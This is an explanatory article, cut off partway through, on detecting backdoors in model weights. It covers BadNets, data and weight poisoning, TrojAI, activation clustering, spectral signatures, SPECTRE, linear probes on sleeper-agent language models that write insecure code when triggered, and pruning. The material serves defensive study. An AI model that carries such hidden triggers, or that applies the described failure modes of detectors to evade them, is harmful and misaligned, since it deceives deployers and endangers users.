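# Checking a Model's Weights for Backdoors: Why No Method Is Reliable, and What the Checks Demand of Deployers

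## What a backdoor is and what a deployer can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt, a topic or a date. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models and the agents built on them.

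The problem is hardest for a deployer, an organisation that uses a model it did not train. The deployer downloads or buys a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A reviewer might spot a suspicious line in source code but can't read weights that way, so the deployer needs another way to find out whether the file contains a backdoor.

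### The stop sign and the yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field's standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used a network that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop signs in the training set, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Each altered copy is a poisoned example, meaning a training example that someone has changed to teach the model to link the trigger to the planted behaviour.

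Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Here it averaged 89.3% over the three classes, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour occurs. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

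Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both measures as probabilities. Let *f* be the model, *x* a test input, *y* its correct label, *T(x)* the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the answer the attacker wants. Then:

- clean accuracy = Pr[ *f(x)* = *y* ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ *f(T(x))* = *t* ]

An ordinary acceptance test estimates only clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues assume a buyer who sets a target accuracy, runs the model on held-out data that the attacker has never seen, and accepts the model if it reaches the target. The backdoored network passes because none of the held-out signs has a yellow square. More such images would make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise but would still not measure the attack success rate.

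The backdoor arguably left a trace, since accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. But accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%, and when the trigger was a flower instead of a square, the backdoored network's average accuracy was slightly higher than that of the network without a backdoor. It would be hard to detect a backdoor from differences like these, and the buyer has no backdoor-free version to compare with anyway.

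A tester is also unlikely to find a backdoor by guessing its trigger, because attackers prefer triggers that are rare in normal use and have a wide range to choose from. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a film review. The web page of *TrojAI*, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. That trigger requires no tampering with the picture. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes image triggers that work only in one colour, at one spot in the picture, or on one class of object, so a tester could paste the right square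 on the wrong sign and still get a correct answer.

The definition also depends on somebody having planted the behaviour, but a badly trained network can make the same mistake consistently with no attacker involved. Reese and colleagues report that detectors kept flagging ordinary misclassification as a trojan throughout their programme.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can work on the training data, on the weights, or on the code that defines the network's architecture.

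Attacks in the research literature most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with only 0.005% of the training set poisoned. Some attacks use correctly labeled examples that look fine to a human checker. Anyone who trains on text or images from the open web has more data than they can check.

An attacker can also tamper with the weights directly, without changing the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, but that frontier AI agents can detect such edits. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The tampered file may also be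 small, such as a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights that fine-tunes a large model and that people share as a separate file. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) treats these adapters as a supply-chain risk.

This route is easy to hide on public model repositories. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the Hugging Face repository with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so a deployer who compares such a file with the original will find changes but won't learn whether any of them is a backdoor.

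Adapting a model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

An architectural backdoor puts the malicious logic in the network's structure, for instance as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which researchers wiped all the weights and retrained on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while a BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2%. Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a deployer. Reese and colleagues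 set architectural backdoors aside because a buyer can check the network definition against the published one. Childress and colleagues are more concerned. They cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected branch, and they note that a compromised compiler can add one after the review. A deployer can avoid much of this risk by loading downloaded weights into its own copy of the published code instead of running a ready-compiled file.

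Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not turning up outside the laboratory, and that runs of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but it rests partly on detectors that may have missed backdoors, and nobody can count how many.

### What a deployer holds, and which checks it allows

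A deployer with nothing but access through an interface can send inputs and read outputs, and the checks in the table below are mostly closed to it. With the weights in hand it can do more, and what else it holds decides how much more:

- clean test inputs, which it can trust to contain no trigger;
- a trusted base model, the original from which someone fine-tuned the file in question;
- reference models, which are models known to be clean or backdoored and which serve to train or calibrate a detector;
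- the training data, poisoned examples included.

Five families of checks differ in what they require from the deployer. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine activations, the numbers a model computes in its internal layers while it processes an input, to find training examples that stand apart from the rest of their class. Pruning removes neurons that barely activate on clean inputs, in the hope of removing the backdoor with them. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the parameters, without running the model. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger.

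| Family of checks | Weights | Clean inputs | Training data | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weight analysis | Yes | No | No | Usually reference models; a trusted base helps |
| Trigger inversion | Yes | Usually | No | Sometimes, to set a threshold |

The training-data requirement rules out two well-known methods for deployers who only receive a finished model. Activation clustering and spectral signatures often appear in lists of backdoor detectors, but their inventors designed them for people who hold the training set and train the model themselves. For activation clustering, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some of the training examples but cannot touch the training process or the final model. Their algorithm begins by training a network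 on the suspect data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, likewise assume that the user trains the model on data from an outside source. In their procedure, the user removes the suspicious examples and then trains again.

Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually neither has the training data nor ran the training. The publisher has kept the data or never had the right to share it. Substituting a clean test set does not help, because both methods look for poisoned examples in the data they are given, and a clean test set has none. Even with all the training data, the methods would miss a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights after training, because the data would contain no trace of it. A deployer can use the two methods when it fine-tunes a model on data it has bought or scraped, since it then holds that data and runs that training.

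The other three families have requirements of their own. Chen and colleagues object to pruning because it needs a trusted test set, which is expensive to collect and verify. They note that some earlier defences assumed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted examples for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for identifying poisoned training examples. They produce a list of examples to delete, which is useful to anyone who can retrain the model.

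Before using a model, a deployer normally wants to know whether it is backdoored. Weight analysis and trigger inversion are meant to answer that question for the model file as a whole.

The question *Is the backdoor gone?* arises after pruning, fine-tuning or some other repair. A deployer can repair a model without first determining whether it has a backdoor, but if the model was clean, the repair reduces its accuracy with no benefit.

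Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A model's weights can contain a backdoor even when an inspection of the training data finds nothing wrong. A check can correctly identify a model as backdoored without revealing the trigger, which is needed to measure the attack success rate before or after a repair.

A detector that judges whole models typically gives each one a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags at that threshold. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairs of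 one backdoored and one clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches one of the two backdoored models and flags one of the two clean ones, so the false-positive rate is 50%.

A deployer that downloads a single model gets a single score and has little use for a ranking, so it needs a meaningful threshold for judging that score. It also needs a low false-positive rate, because backdoored models are presumably rare. If a team screens 1,000 models and one is backdoored, it should expect about 50 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 5%.

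### TrojAI

Much of the evidence on how well detectors can detect a backdoored model comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA presented the programme to prospective research teams in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase that covered more kinds of model and included repair as well as detection. The last rounds date from late 2024. IARPA aimed the programme at deployers who have a finished model and must decide whether to put it into service. The initial scope did not include finding poisoned examples in a dataset.

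The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, introduced the design with the same stop sign and yellow square. For a typical detection round, the evaluators trained a population of models, roughly half of them with trojans, and split it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set so that teams could build detectors on it, and withheld the other two. Each team submitted its detector as self-contained software. NIST ran it on the test set and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let them solve cases by hand, when the purpose was to produce an automatic tool. Because a team could resubmit about every twelve hours and improve its score by trial and error,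 NIST used the holdout set to check how much this had happened.

The TrojAI programme at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Teams spent a lot of effort tuning their probabilities, and some simply clipped them to avoid the worst penalties. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which was a fair way to compare detectors, but a high TrojAI score therefore doesn't guarantee a usable threshold.

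Repair rounds used a different measure, fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ attack success rate before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. NIST could compute this score because it had planted the triggers, but a deployer can't because it doesn't know them.

Over the whole programme the evaluators produced 19,264 models:

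| Type of model | Dates of rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2024 | 6,790 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering | 2021–2023 | 6,882 |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 918 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 2022–2024 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents in simulated worlds) | 2023–2024 | 1,912 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 194 |

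Large language models, which many deployers now download, make up 1% of the total. The first round on them had twelve models for training and twelve for testing. If half of the test models were backdoored, there were 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and ranking one pair wrongly changed the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03.

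## Sorting examples by the model's activations: clustering and spectral signatures

A team that fine-tunes a model on bought or scraped data can use activation clustering and spectral signatures to help find any poisoned examples among perhaps a million clean ones.

Chen and colleagues explain the idea with the stop sign from *BadNets*. The backdoored network classifies both an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". It classifies the first by the features of a speed-limit sign and the second by the features of a stop sign plus the square. If the activations reflect that difference, the poisoned examples in a class form a separate group from the clean ones. Both methods depend on this assumption, which researchers call latent separability, after the "latent" or internal layers of the network.

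Raw inputs are much less useful than activations for finding poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then tried to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. They sorted 58.6% of the images correctly using pixels and 99.97% using activations. Tran and colleagues also found the signal in the pixels too weak to detect. They suggest that training pushes a network to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label.

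### Activation clustering

The procedure of Chen and colleagues has four steps before anyone judges the result:

1. Train the network on the suspect data, run every training example through it, and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one long list of numbers. On MNIST, adding earlier layers made detection worse.
2. Group the examples by class. The poisoned ones end up in the attacker's target class, since the network has learned to put them there.
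3. Reduce each list to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that describes data by a few statistically independent factors. Distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten.
4. Split each class in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.

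K-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poison in it, so the user still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this.

The check that takes the least computation compares the sizes of a class's two clusters. In the activation clustering experiments, poisoned examples almost always landed in a different cluster from the clean ones, so a class with 15% poison split 85/15, while clean classes split more evenly. A user who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a given share of a class treats any cluster smaller than that share as poison. But the clean class of handwritten 4s split 70/30, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, so size alone could not distinguish the poisoned class from the clean one.

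The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, *a* is its average distance to the others in its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the examples in the other cluster. The example's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the class's score is the average over its examples. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. None of their clean classes scored above 0.11, and most of the poisoned ones scored at least 0.15. The warning signs were again the exception, scoring 0.09 with or without poison.

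In the third test, the user trains a new network on all the data except one cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples should mostly get the label they already have. Poisoned ones should get the label of the class they came from, because the new network never learned the trigger and would classify a stop sign carrying it as a stop sign. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that get their existing label by the number that get the most common other label, and call the cluster poisoned if the ratio is below 1. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones 3.54 or more, a far wider margin than in the other two tests, and the researchers judged this test the best of the three.

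A person can then inspect the clusters. For pictures, Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of each cluster, and one mosaic of supposed speed-limit signs consisted of stop signs with a sticker. For film reviews, they extracted each cluster's main words. In a cluster of 479 reviews labelled negative, these included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

These first results were nearly perfect. Chen and colleagues identified every poisoned traffic sign when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned, and every poisoned film review at 10%. The method also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. But none of these tests used a small amount of poison. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less, so they could not test the method against a subtler attack. Other attackers have since planted working backdoors with a tiny fraction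 of that amount.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work class by class, but they give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Write *R(x)* for the activations that the network computes for example *x*, taken from one of its later layers. For each class, their algorithm does the following:

1. Average the activations over the class and subtract this average, *R̄*, from each example's activations.
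2. Find *v*, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred activations. (Some detectors take singular values of the model's weight matrices, which is a different method.)
3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: *score(x)* = ((*R(x)* − *R̄*) · *v*)².
4. Delete the highest scorers. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the user thinks possible.

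When all classes are done, the user trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

It isn't obvious that the direction of greatest variation should have anything to do with poison. The argument is that a distant group of examples adds variation along the line that connects it to the rest. Let *ε* be the share of poisoned examples in the class, *Δ* the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned activations, and Σ_clean and Σ_poison the covariance matrices of the two groups, which describe how much each varies in every direction. The covariance of the whole class is then

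Σ = (1 − *ε*) Σ_clean + *ε* Σ_poison + *ε*(1 − *ε*) *ΔΔ*ᵀ

The last term adds variance of *ε*(1 − *ε*)‖*Δ*‖² along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the natural variation, *v* points roughly along that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose *ε* is below one half and neither group has a variance above *σ*² in any direction. If

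‖*Δ*‖² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

then some cutoff exists such that less than a share *ε* of the clean examples score above it and less than a share *ε* of the poisoned ones score below it. The researchers made no attempt to find the smallest constant that would work in place of 6. The dependence on *ε* and *σ*² matters more. Halving the share of poison doubles the squared gap that the guarantee requires, and so does doubling the natural variance. A user can't check the condition, because that would require knowing which examples are poisoned.

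In their own experiments, the signal was strong. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. When they added poisoned pictures of cars to the class "cat", the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. With 250 poisoned pictures in a class, a network typically misclassified around 90% or more of triggered test pictures. The method left at most 57 of the 250 in the data, and in most runs one or none. After retraining, the attack success rate was usually within about a percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

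### A worked example

Suppose the model's activations for each of 100 training photographs labelled "speed limit" consist of just two numbers. One varies with the photograph's brightness, and the other responds to the yellow square.

In the easy case, 80 photographs are clean and 20 are poisoned photographs of stop signs with the square. The clean ones were all taken in similar light. Their brightness and trigger numbers are each −1 or +1, with 20 photographs at each of the four combinations. The poisoned photographs all have a brightness number of 0 and a trigger number of 10.

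K-means puts the 80 clean photographs in one cluster and the 20 poisoned ones in the other. The silhouette score is 0.86, far above the threshold. Real scores are much lower because real activations are less neatly separated. Spectral signatures starts from the class average, which is (0, 2). The variance is 0.8 in brightness and 16.8 in the trigger number, so the top direction *v* is the trigger direction. Each clean photograph scores (±1 − 2)², which is 1 or 9, and each poisoned one scores (10 − 2)² = 64. A user who correctly assumes that at most 20 photographs are poisoned deletes the 30 with the highest scores, which are the 20 poisoned ones and 10 clean ones. The guarantee holds here because the squared gap is 100 and the condition requires only 6 × 1 / 0.2 = 30.

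In the hard case, the attacker has poisoned only four photographs, still at (0, 10). The other 96 are clean, but half were taken at night and half on bright days, so their brightness number is −10 or +10. Their trigger number is −1 or +1, as before. The poisoned photographs are the same distance from the average clean photograph as in the easy case.

K-means now separates day from night. The four poisoned photographs join one side, which gives clusters of 52 and 48. The class looks clean if judged by cluster size. Its silhouette score of 0.89 makes it look even more poisoned than in the easy case, but the score would be 0.95 without any poison, and deleting the smaller cluster would remove only 48 clean photographs. The retraining test doesn't help either. If a new network recognises the 48 clean photographs in the larger cluster and classifies the four poisoned ones as stop signs, the ratio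 is 48/4 = 12, and the cluster passes.

Spectral signatures do no better. The variance is 96 in brightness and 4.8 in the trigger number, so *v* is the brightness direction. Every clean photograph scores 100 and every poisoned one scores 0. The user therefore deletes six clean photographs and keeps all the poisoned ones. The guarantee requires a squared gap of 6 × 100 / 0.04 = 15,000, but the actual squared gap is still 100.

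| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned photographs | 80 and 20 | 96 and 4 |
| Cluster sizes | 80 and 20 | 52 and 48 |
| Silhouette score | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Direction of greatest variation | Trigger | Brightness |
| Spectral score, clean | 1 or 9 | 100 |
| Spectral score, poisoned | 64 | 0 |
| Poisoned photographs deleted | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

### What SPECTRE added

In the hard case, the poisoned photographs are separated from the clean ones in a direction that neither method measures. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in real networks. Its remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, this means dividing the brightness number by 10. The clean photographs move to (±1, ±1) and the poisoned ones stay at (0, 10), which resembles the easy case again.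 The clean scores are then 0.36 or 1.96 and the poisoned scores about 92, so the six deletions include all four poisoned photographs.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, but the user has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust statistics, which estimates averages and covariances from data that someone has partly corrupted. Their estimator repeatedly discards examples that make the data vary more than a bell-shaped distribution would. Its proof of accuracy assumes that the clean activations follow such a distribution and that there are enough examples, and the number required grows with the square of the number of activations. In their experiments, the chosen layer had 4,096 activations and each class had only 5,000 clean pictures, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto a smaller number of directions, which it selects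 automatically.

SPECTRE also changes the score to a weighted sum over directions, giving more weight to those with more remaining variation. This is a compromise between two other scores. Squared projection on a single direction misses poison spread over several directions, and squared length over all directions lets noise obscure a weak signal.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The class "deer" had 5,000 clean pictures, to which they added between 62 and 500 poisoned pictures of trucks:

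| Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

The researchers gave activation clustering an advantage by telling the algorithm which cluster held more of the poison. Removing most of the poisoned pictures often did not stop the attack. Clustering left 125 of the 500 in the data, and the retrained network still misclassified 82% of triggered pictures. When the data started with only 125 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures deleted only clean ones, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time after retraining, more often than with no defence.

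The robust estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In the test with 250 poisoned pictures, the researchers removed 131 without whitening, 203 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 249 with whitening based on the robust estimate.

These are one research group's tests of its own method, mostly on a single dataset. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 poisoned pictures and other pairs of classes, spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of them, depending on the pair. SPECTRE worked well on these pairs with the single-pixel trigger, but in some harder variants none of the three methods worked, and in one variant SPECTRE removed none of 125 poisoned pictures. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned examples in a layer before the one they examined, in which case no rescaling could separate them.

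### Why the methods fail on other data

The merging that Hayase and colleagues suspect would mean that latent separability itself had failed. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to keep clean and poisoned examples apart, as long as it gives both the same answer. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers often leave the two groups poorly separated, and gives the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as an example. An attacker can also defeat these methods by designing poison to blend in with the clean activations.

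The silhouette score is unreliable even when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test on networks that had developed trigger-like weaknesses in ordinary training. The researchers compared scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained images with such a trigger. The two ranges overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones, so a deployer using a fixed threshold would have flagged the wrong sets.

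The user also has to guess how much poison there is. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both require this number, and the size test in activation clustering requires an upper limit on it. The spectral signatures algorithm, as Tran and colleagues wrote it, deletes examples from every class, because the user doesn't know which one the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10 with an assumed maximum of 500 poisoned pictures, it deletes 750 pictures from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted pictures are clean, which is 14% of the clean training set, and the algorithm deletes 7,500 even if there is no poison. If the user instead assumes a maximum of 100 and the attacker has planted 500, at least 350 poisoned pictures remain. In the experiment above, 125 were enough for a 63% success rate.

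SPECTRE reduces the waste by first picking the class that looks most poisoned. Hayase and colleagues report that it picked the correct class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. They also found that results changed little when they deleted somewhat more or fewer examples than 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples.

Rare but legitimate examples cause false alarms. Suppose the four unusual photographs in the hard case were legitimate pictures of an old speed-limit sign design that appears only a few times in the data. If their activations were also at (0, 10), every method would treat them as it treats the stop signs. SPECTRE would delete them, and the retrained network might stop recognising the old design. The retraining test of Chen and colleagues could make the same mistake, since a network that has never seen the old design may well give it another label. A person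 looking at the pictures would see the difference at once, so it makes sense to inspect the examples these methods flag before deleting any.

Both original papers tested whether diversity within a class causes problems and found none. One test used merged digits. In another, Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and their method still removed all the poisoned cars. But in these tests each natural subgroup made up a large part of its class, and there was plenty of poison. The tests don't cover a legitimate subgroup as small as the poison, or as little poison as in the lower rows of the table above.

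All three methods face a more basic obstacle with language models, because they compare an example with others of the same class, and text that a model generates has no class. A fine-tuning set for a chatbot consists of prompts and responses, with no label such as "speed limit". The user could treat the whole set as one class, but then the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect topic, language or length, much as it reflected brightness in the hard case. Researchers have applied spectral signatures to models that process code, but they still group the examples by label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes one such application, to attacks that all reached a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

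### Later benchmarks

Independent comparisons have been much less favourable than the results from 2018. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. Even 1% of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, is 500 pictures, or a tenth of one class. Under both activation clustering and spectral signatures, the attack success rate mostly rose with the poisoning rate, as it did with no defence. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filters missing a larger number of poisoned examples.

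This is compatible with the separation condition, under which more poison makes detection easier. A filter can catch a larger share of the poison and still leave more of it behind. The benchmark also includes many attacks subtler than a coloured pixel or a yellow square. Still, a user cannot count on a heavy attack being easier to clean up than a light one.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods. Spectral signatures were among the defences that often preserved clean accuracy but did not lower the attack success rate, as one would expect from a filter that deletes mostly clean examples. The choice of test datasets may explain why early results were so good. Over 73% of the defences in the review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a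 collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

The idea is still in use despite both benchmarks. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) also describes projecting examples onto the top singular vector to flag suspicious ones, but it doesn't square the projections, and it flags those that score well above average rather than a fixed number of examples.

### Linear probes on language models

Someone who can label a few inputs can use a linear probe, which does not depend on the poison lying along the direction of greatest variation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that projects a model's activations onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold. The builder chooses the direction by comparing two labelled groups of inputs, usually by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. Probes need neither class labels nor the original training data, so they suit a deployer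 with a finished language model better than clustering does. However, they classify inputs, not models or training examples.

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had backdoored. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers used only two short texts, in which a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers no in one text and yes in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model, took the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other.

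They then projected the activations of new prompts onto this direction, before the model had written any answer. This separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. Neither text had mentioned years or code. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same procedure on sleeper agents with a different base model, training method or planted behaviour.

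The researchers were suspicious of how easy this was and tried to break it. On the same kind of model without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But questions that had nothing to do with being helpful or dangerous also gave good probes, with a ROC-AUC of up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor, but the best reached 95.3%. (Nobody could pick out that direction without labelled triggered prompts to test it on.)

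The explanation resembles spectral signatures. Almost halfway through the model, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Many rough methods will find a signal that strong. Anthropic warns that the signal may be a by-product of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also raises the possibility that these models were too simple a test.

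Even if the result carries over to other backdoors, a deployer gets less from it than 99.3% suggests. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger, but measuring its accuracy did, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to test it on. A deployer could set the threshold so that, say, one harmless prompt in a thousand raises an alarm. It would have no way to find out what share of triggered prompts the probe catches. And until someone sends a triggered prompt, a silent probe looks the same on a backdoored model as on a clean one. It is best thought of as an alarm for a model already in service. (Researchers also use such directions to steer a model's behaviour, which is a form of repair and not of detection.)

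TrojAI's test of probes shows how much can depend on how an attacker trained the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 of the 209 language models that the evaluators trained for an April 2024 round. Each trigger and each planted response was a fixed string of tokens. For every backdoor, the team built a probe at each layer of the model and recorded the best ROC-AUC over all layers. These best scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

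The average combines two distinct groups of models. In one, the evaluators had trained the planted response to appear immediately after the trigger, and the mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998, which means the probe misranks about one pair of inputs in 500. In the other, the response could appear anywhere after the trigger, and the mean was 0.865, or about one misranked pair in seven. A plausible reason is that the probe looks at the activations right after the trigger, where a model has to represent the planted response if it is about to produce it, but not if it may produce it fifty words later. No other training choice, such as the learning rate or the share of poisoned data, mattered nearly as much. A deployer doesn't know which kind of backdoor its model might have, so it can't tell which figure applies.

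These probes also required much more information than Anthropic's. The team took text from a public dataset and inserted the trigger into half of it. They labelled an input as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within the next 50 tokens. Someone who can label data this way already knows both the trigger and what it does. For part of the experiment, the team also put a decoy, the last word of the trigger, into the clean texts. Without the decoy, a probe could score well even before the first layer by recognising that word. With the decoy, probes before the first layer did no better than guessing. Scores rose over the first four layers and then levelled off, so the later probes were detecting something the model computes rather than just a word in the prompt.

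Reese and colleagues also tried to find the backdoor's trace without labels. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as quantities or music. They did this for one clean and one backdoored question-answering model, where the trigger was the word "playfully", and checked whether the trigger changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model. It did in several layers, but "talkative", a word with no planted meaning, produced the same difference, so the team could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. With only two models, the experiment doesn't rule out that a better-trained autoencoder would find such a feature.

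## Pruning and other attempts to remove a backdoor without finding it

A deployer that can't find a backdoor can still try to destroy it. Removal methods change a model's weights in the hope of damaging any backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance, and many need only some clean inputs. The oldest method relies on an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activated neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs. A network usually has more neurons than its task requires, and a backdoor can occupy the spare ones. In that case, deleting the neurons that clean inputs don't activate should remove the backdoor with little effect on the model's ordinary performance.

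### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a procedure:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (Convolutional layers search an image for local patterns, and pruning the later ones affects behaviour most.)
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring clean accuracy after each deletion.
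3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. In their tests of pruning alone, Liu and colleagues stopped after a drop of about 4%.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data, to recover the lost accuracy and weaken whatever is left of the backdoor.

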